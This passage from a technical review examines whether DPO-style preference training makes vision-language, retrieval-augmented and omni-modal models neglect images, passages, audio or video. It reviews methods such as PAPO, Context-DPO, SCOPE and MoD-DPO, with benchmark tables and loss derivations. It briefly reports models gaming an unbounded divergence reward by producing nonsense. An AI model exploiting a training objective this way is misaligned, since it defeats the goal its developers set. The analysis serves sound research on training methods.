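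$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PAPO}}=\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m_{\mathrm{mask}},q)\big]-\eta_1 H[\pi_\theta]-\eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}]$$

The masked image is usually missing a random 60% of its patches. The last two terms penalize entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible outputs.

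On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PAPO scored 61.7 on average, compared with 58.8 for GRPO. On tasks that depend heavily on vision, it averaged 59.4 compared with 54.1, but three quarters of that gain came from a single counting test. PAPO also made 30.5% fewer perception errors.

The entropy terms are there because the divergence has no upper limit, and a model can increase it, and so its reward, by producing nonsense. When the weight γ was 0.04 instead of 0.02, a 3B model collapsed despite the entropy terms, and its average score fell from 49.9 to 34.4. In another collapsed run, the model wrote words unrelated to the problem. Training collapsed sooner with completely black images than with partial masks. As with mDPO's cropped images, the objective rewards a difference between the two images whether or not it is the right difference.

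*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that rewards divergence when parts of the image are missing but also penalizes it when the image is merely noisy. On the same 7B model, it averaged 65.2 on general reasoning tests, compared with 62.0 for GRPO and 63.7 for PAPO. On medical questions, it averaged 76.4, compared with 70.4 for GRPO and 72.4 for PAPO.

Part of their motivation was a blind test in which GRPO models lost little accuracy without images, and a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 3.5 points higher on MathVista with the images removed. The second result may be weak evidence about DAPO in general, because their DAPO model's scores on five benchmarks match, to the last reported digit, those of a DAPO run that Wang and colleagues describe as having collapsed late in training. A collapsed model could easily do better on some inputs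 without images.

Random masks often hide something irrelevant, in which case the answer should stay the same. *SIVA-RL* (2026) tries to distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones by swapping patches within the image and checking whether a frozen copy of the model then gets a lower reward. If it does, training pushes the outputs for the original and altered images apart; otherwise, training can keep them close together. This could fail when the frozen copy answers from its language prior, because its reward would not fall even if the swap had destroyed the evidence. Training might then teach the model to ignore a change that should affect its answer.

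*Faithful-MR1* (2026) instead masks the regions annotated as relevant, finds the words in the model's answer whose probabilities shift, and rewards correct answers that attend to the image at those words. The annotations make it less likely that the mask covers something irrelevant, but the reward still depends on attention. Pairs like those in *VisualFLIP* would show more directly whether the answers change when the evidence changes.

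## Does the same neglect affect retrieved text, documents, audio and video?

The DPO loss is not specific to images. The two answers in a preference pair share the same prompt, which may include a retrieved passage, a scanned page, a soundtrack or a video. If the answers differ in some other way that predicts which one is preferred, training can increase the margin without using these inputs. One can split the reward as before, with the passage or soundtrack in place of the image.

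Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that with several inputs "DPO may also ignore specific input components". They suggested comparing the same answer under two versions of the neglected input, but tested this only on images.

Retrieved text is a useful test because language models process text well. If a model also neglects a retrieved passage, a weak vision encoder can't fully explain the neglect. Ko and colleagues found that removing a helpful caption barely changes the DPO margin, which already suggests that the encoder isn't the only cause.

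### Training models to follow a passage

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a search to use in its answer. The model may instead rely on facts it learned in earlier training. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA, a benchmark in which the passages conflict with those facts. They had ChatGPT-4 write passages around facts from Wikidata, then replaced key names with false ones.

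One passage falsely says that the footballer Bobby Moore is American and that Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question is who is head of state in Moore's country of citizenship. A model that follows the passage answers "Željko Komšić", and one that relies on memory answers "Charles III". DPO uses the first as the preferred answer and the second as the rejected one. Both answers come from the same templates, so the model can't easily tell them apart by style.

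Before training, most models often ignored the passage. GPT-4o followed it on only 12.1% of ConFiQA's single-step questions. The table shows how often four open models gave the passage's answer. The comparison prompt presents the passage as an opinion and adds instructions. Natural Questions here pairs real search questions with altered passages.

| Model | ConFiQA, before | ConFiQA, prompt only | ConFiQA, after DPO | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, prompt only | Natural Questions, after DPO |
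|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 92.3% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 69.7% | 60.7% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 78.6% | 54.5% | 85.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 74.3% | 54.8% | 87.0% | 92.5% |

DPO made every model follow the passage much more often. The paper's headline gain of 280% for Qwen2-7B is an average of relative improvements. The hardest questions contributed the most to it, with the rate rising from 10.0% to 54.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers raised the rates in the table by less than two percentage points. Bi and colleagues take this as evidence that the contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters, but the small change could also mean that the fine-tuning was too light.

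### Reading or deferring?

In these pairs, the preferred answer is always the false one. A model that has memorised the facts could rank every pair correctly without the passage, by favouring the answer that contradicts them. The trained models must use the passage when they answer, since they could hardly produce Komšić's name without it. But they may have been able to use it before DPO, which may only have trained them to suppress the memorised answer.

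The prompt results support this explanation. On Natural Questions, the prompt achieved 71% to 85% of DPO's gain without training, so the models could already find the passage's answer in many of these cases. The ConFiQA results are less consistent, because the prompt slightly lowered Llama-3-8B's rate.

Bi and colleagues also tested the models without passages on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. No score changed by more than 2.2 points, so the models had not learned to give false answers in general. They could still have learned to rely less on memorized knowledge whenever the prompt contains a passage, which a test without passages can't detect.

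A true or irrelevant passage would be a better test. The ConFiQA pipeline writes a true passage before altering it, so the data could also include the reverse of each pair. With the true passage, "Charles III" would become the preferred answer, and favouring the false answer would no longer lower the loss.

The distinction matters because real searches return wrong and irrelevant passages. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one claim in the evidence for questions that models had answered correctly on their own. Telling the models to prioritize the documents, instead of letting them use their own knowledge, raised the share of misled answers by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three datasets. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from its context. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although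 it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages. Both studies changed the models' instructions, not their training, but preference training that rewards deference to retrieved text could have similar effects.

Other work on faithfulness to passages leaves the same question open. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) uses preference optimization to make models reuse the source's wording, and describes this as building trust in the context. But a model can copy a sentence accurately and still choose one that doesn't answer the user's question. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) warns that existing methods make models more faithful to the context but also more likely to misinterpret it.

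### Training models to resist misleading text

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, trained models in the opposite direction, to resist misleading context. They collected questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a misleading hint, such as a false note from an answer key. They used the correct answer as the preferred response and the misled answer as the rejected one. One version of DPO used only the misleading contexts. Their own method, SCOPE, used the same two answers with four contexts in equal proportion: none, misleading, correct and irrelevant.

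The table shows accuracy on 1,000 separate questions.

| Model | DPO training | No context | Misleading context | Correct context | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Misleading contexts only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | All four contexts | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% |
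| Qwen3-4B | Misleading contexts only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | All four contexts | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% |

After training on misleading contexts alone, Llama did worse with a correct hint than with no hint. If it had ignored the context, it would have scored about the same in both cases. Instead, it seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer the context supports. The effect was much weaker in Qwen, whose accuracy with correct hints fell by 2.7 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

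SCOPE avoided this problem, but its loss doesn't require the model to use the context either. The correct answer is preferred under all four contexts, so a model could satisfy every comparison by ignoring them. The trained Llama model still used the context. A correct hint raised its accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 9.0 before training, and a misleading hint lowered it by 8.9 points, compared with 15.1. Teaching a model to extract answers from the context would require questions it can't answer without the context, paired with contexts that support different answers.

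### The same passage as text and as an image

A VLM can receive a document as text or as an image of the page. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) tested both forms with passages that contradict a model's memory. On ConflictQA, one of its two datasets, nine of 13 models followed the passage more often when it was an image than when it was text, though mostly by small margins. The models therefore had no general bias towards text.

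When a model received a text passage and an image of another passage with a different answer, the order often decided which one it followed. Lee and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{gap}=\frac{F_I-F_T}{F_I+F_T}\times100$$

where $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the rates at which the model followed the image and the text. The gap is 100 if it follows only the image and −100 if it follows only the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever source came last.

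Lee and colleagues then trained this model with DPO on 1,834 pairs. Each pair has a question and an image of a passage that gives a false answer, with the true answer as the preferred response and the passage's answer as the rejected one. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the true answers, with 786 additional examples in which an image contradicts a description. The table shows the gap on ConflictQA. The starting values differ slightly between the two experiments.

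| Training | Image first, before | Image first, after | Text first, before | Text first, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | −68.9 | −88.1 | 68.5 | 65.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −69.0 | −67.1 | 73.8 | 52.0 |

DPO reduced the average rate of following the image from 41.1% to 38.2%. But the gap between following the image and following the text changed mostly when the image came first, where the model already favoured the text. When the text came first, DPO barely weakened the model's preference for the image.

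The preferred answer in these pairs is always the true one, the reverse of Context-DPO, so a model can learn to rank the pairs from memory without reading the image. They also never reward the model for following an accurate image. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning made the model follow misleading images less often when they were the only evidence (83.3%, down from 92.9%) and accurate ones slightly more often (83.9%, up from 80.4%). Because fine-tuning used extra data and a higher learning rate, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

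DPO may not have made the model rely more on its memory. The published figures imply that, when the image came first, the model followed the text in about 81% of cases after training, up from 70%. This assumes that the combined rate of following either source was the same in both orders after training, as it nearly was before. Both sources are false in the main experiments, and if they were here too, the model often replaced one false answer with another.

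### Using the text of a post to describe its image

Alt-text is a short description of an online image for blind and low-vision readers. It often depends on the surrounding post. For example, a picture may show a character whose name, Elsa, appears only in the post. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *MCM-DPO*, extended the image comparison from their earlier method, CHiP, to this text. Their contextual loss compares the same alt-text *y<sub>w</sub>* with the real post *c<sub>w</sub>* and a randomly chosen one *c<sub>l</sub>*:

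$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{context}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(m,c_w,q,y_w)-r(m,c_l,q,y_w)\big)$$

A model can't satisfy this comparison by recognizing damaged input, since both posts are genuine. Favoring certain posts doesn't help on average either, because any post can be right in one example and wrong in another. But random posts may be too easy to rule out, as random images seemed to be in CHiP. A model might learn to match a post's topic to the alt-text without learning to find the name it needs.

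The full objective has seven comparisons, which vary the answer, the image and the post separately and in every combination. In the four that vary the answer, people wrote the preferred alt-text and Gemini helped to produce the rejected one, so the model may be able to tell them apart by authorship, using the text alone. These four carry 57% of the total weight.

Fu and colleagues report that MCM-DPO consistently outperformed DPO and supervised fine-tuning at generating alt-text for posts from Twitter and Pinterest. The improvement could come from any of the method's seven comparisons. Swapping the post at test time would show whether the model had learned to use it.

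### Separating sound from video in MoD-DPO

Omni-modal models take both audio and video, so they can neglect either one in favour of the other or of text. *OmniDPO* (2025) addressed this with preference pairs for each kind of input. *MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) went further by specifying which input should matter for each question. If the question is whether a dog is barking, changing the sound should affect the answer, but changing the picture should not.

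For a question *q* about the video *v*, with audio *a*, they add two terms to the goal behind DPO:

$$-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a',v,q)\big]+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a,v',q)\big]$$

The first term penalizes a change in the output when the audio is corrupted (*a′*). The second rewards a change when the video is corrupted (*v′*). For questions about sound, audio and video swap roles.

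From this goal they derive a loss $-\log\sigma(M)$. If *D* is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the new margin is

$$M=\tau D_\theta(a,v)-\beta D_{\mathrm{ref}}(a,v)-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}D_\theta(a',v)+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}D_\theta(a,v')$$

The paper sets τ to $\beta+\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$, but solving the stated goal gives $\beta+\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$. With the published settings, these are 0.17 and 0.07.

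The optimizer treats the two terms with corrupted inputs as constants, so they affect only how much each pair counts. If the model still favours the preferred answer by 20 units of log-probability when the video is corrupted, a $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$ of 0.05 adds 1 to the margin. For a pair whose margin would otherwise be zero, this lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.27. The method therefore puts less weight on pairs that the model can rank without the relevant input, much like Li and colleagues' reweighting with a text-only reward model. The method never trains directly on the corrupted copies, so a model can't lower the loss simply by learning to detect the corruption.

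An extended version, MoD-DPO++, adds a penalty γ on answers that the frozen reference model finds likely from the question alone. Putting the penalized reward into the margin subtracts

$$\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid q)}$$

This seems to work against the penalty's purpose, because it gives more weight to pairs where the text already favours the preferred answer and less to pairs where the text favours the rejected one. The paper's final loss instead places this term outside the sigmoid, where it would have no effect on training because it depends only on the frozen model. The code may use a different form.

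### What MoD-DPO changed

Chaubey and colleagues trained a model on 18,112 preference pairs from 10,854 videos. The rejected answers used information from the wrong input, such as describing the picture when the question was about sound. Many clips combined audio and video from different files, so that the picture no longer predicted the sound.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on two benchmarks. AVHBench has questions about the video when the audio is misleading, about the audio when the video is misleading, and about whether the two match. CMM measures perception accuracy on things that are present and hallucination resistance on things that are absent.

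| Training | AVHBench, video | AVHBench, audio | AVHBench, matching | CMM, perception | CMM, resistance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84.2% | 77.4% | 54.7% | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 59.3% | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| OmniDPO | 85.3% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| MoD-DPO | 87.7% | 82.5% | 69.1% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| MoD-DPO++ | 88.2% | 83.4% | 69.7% | 89.2% | 87.2% |

Both versions beat DPO and OmniDPO on all five measures, even though the baselines were trained for four epochs and MoD-DPO++ for one. MoD-DPO++ also outperformed DPO on general tests of audio, video and both together.

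On the part of CMM that tests over-reliance on language, MoD-DPO++ raised perception accuracy only from 74.2% to 74.9% and hallucination resistance only from 83.2% to 83.8%. On the part that tests over-reliance on vision, the gains were 3.5 and 7.4 points. The method seems to have reduced confusion between sound and picture more than it reduced reliance on text. That confusion is a different problem from the one in image DPO and may be more common in omni-modal models, since *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) found that most of them favour visual input.

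An ablation makes the new terms look more effective than they are, because its baseline uses the untrained model's scores. Turning off all the new terms should give plain DPO instead. The text-only penalty alone averaged 73.9% on AVHBench, above this baseline's 72.1% but below plain DPO's 74.5%. The sensitivity term alone averaged 77.0%, which is still better than DPO.

Chaubey and colleagues also measured how much corrupting each input lowered the average log-likelihood of the correct answer on AVHBench's video questions. Corrupting the video lowered it by 1.50 before training and by 2.48 after MoD-DPO++. Corrupting the audio lowered it by 1.09 before and 0.25 after. The trained model was more sensitive to the video, which was relevant to the questions, and less sensitive to the irrelevant audio.

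They did not run this test on the model trained with plain DPO, so it doesn't show whether ordinary preference training makes a model neglect sound or video. Their benchmark scores don't show this either, because plain DPO slightly improved the AVHBench results but lowered perception accuracy on CMM. An equivalent of the Bunny experiment would run DPO on these pairs without the soundtrack or the video. Testing the resulting models on one video with two soundtracks, only one with a barking dog, would show whether their answers still depend on the sound.
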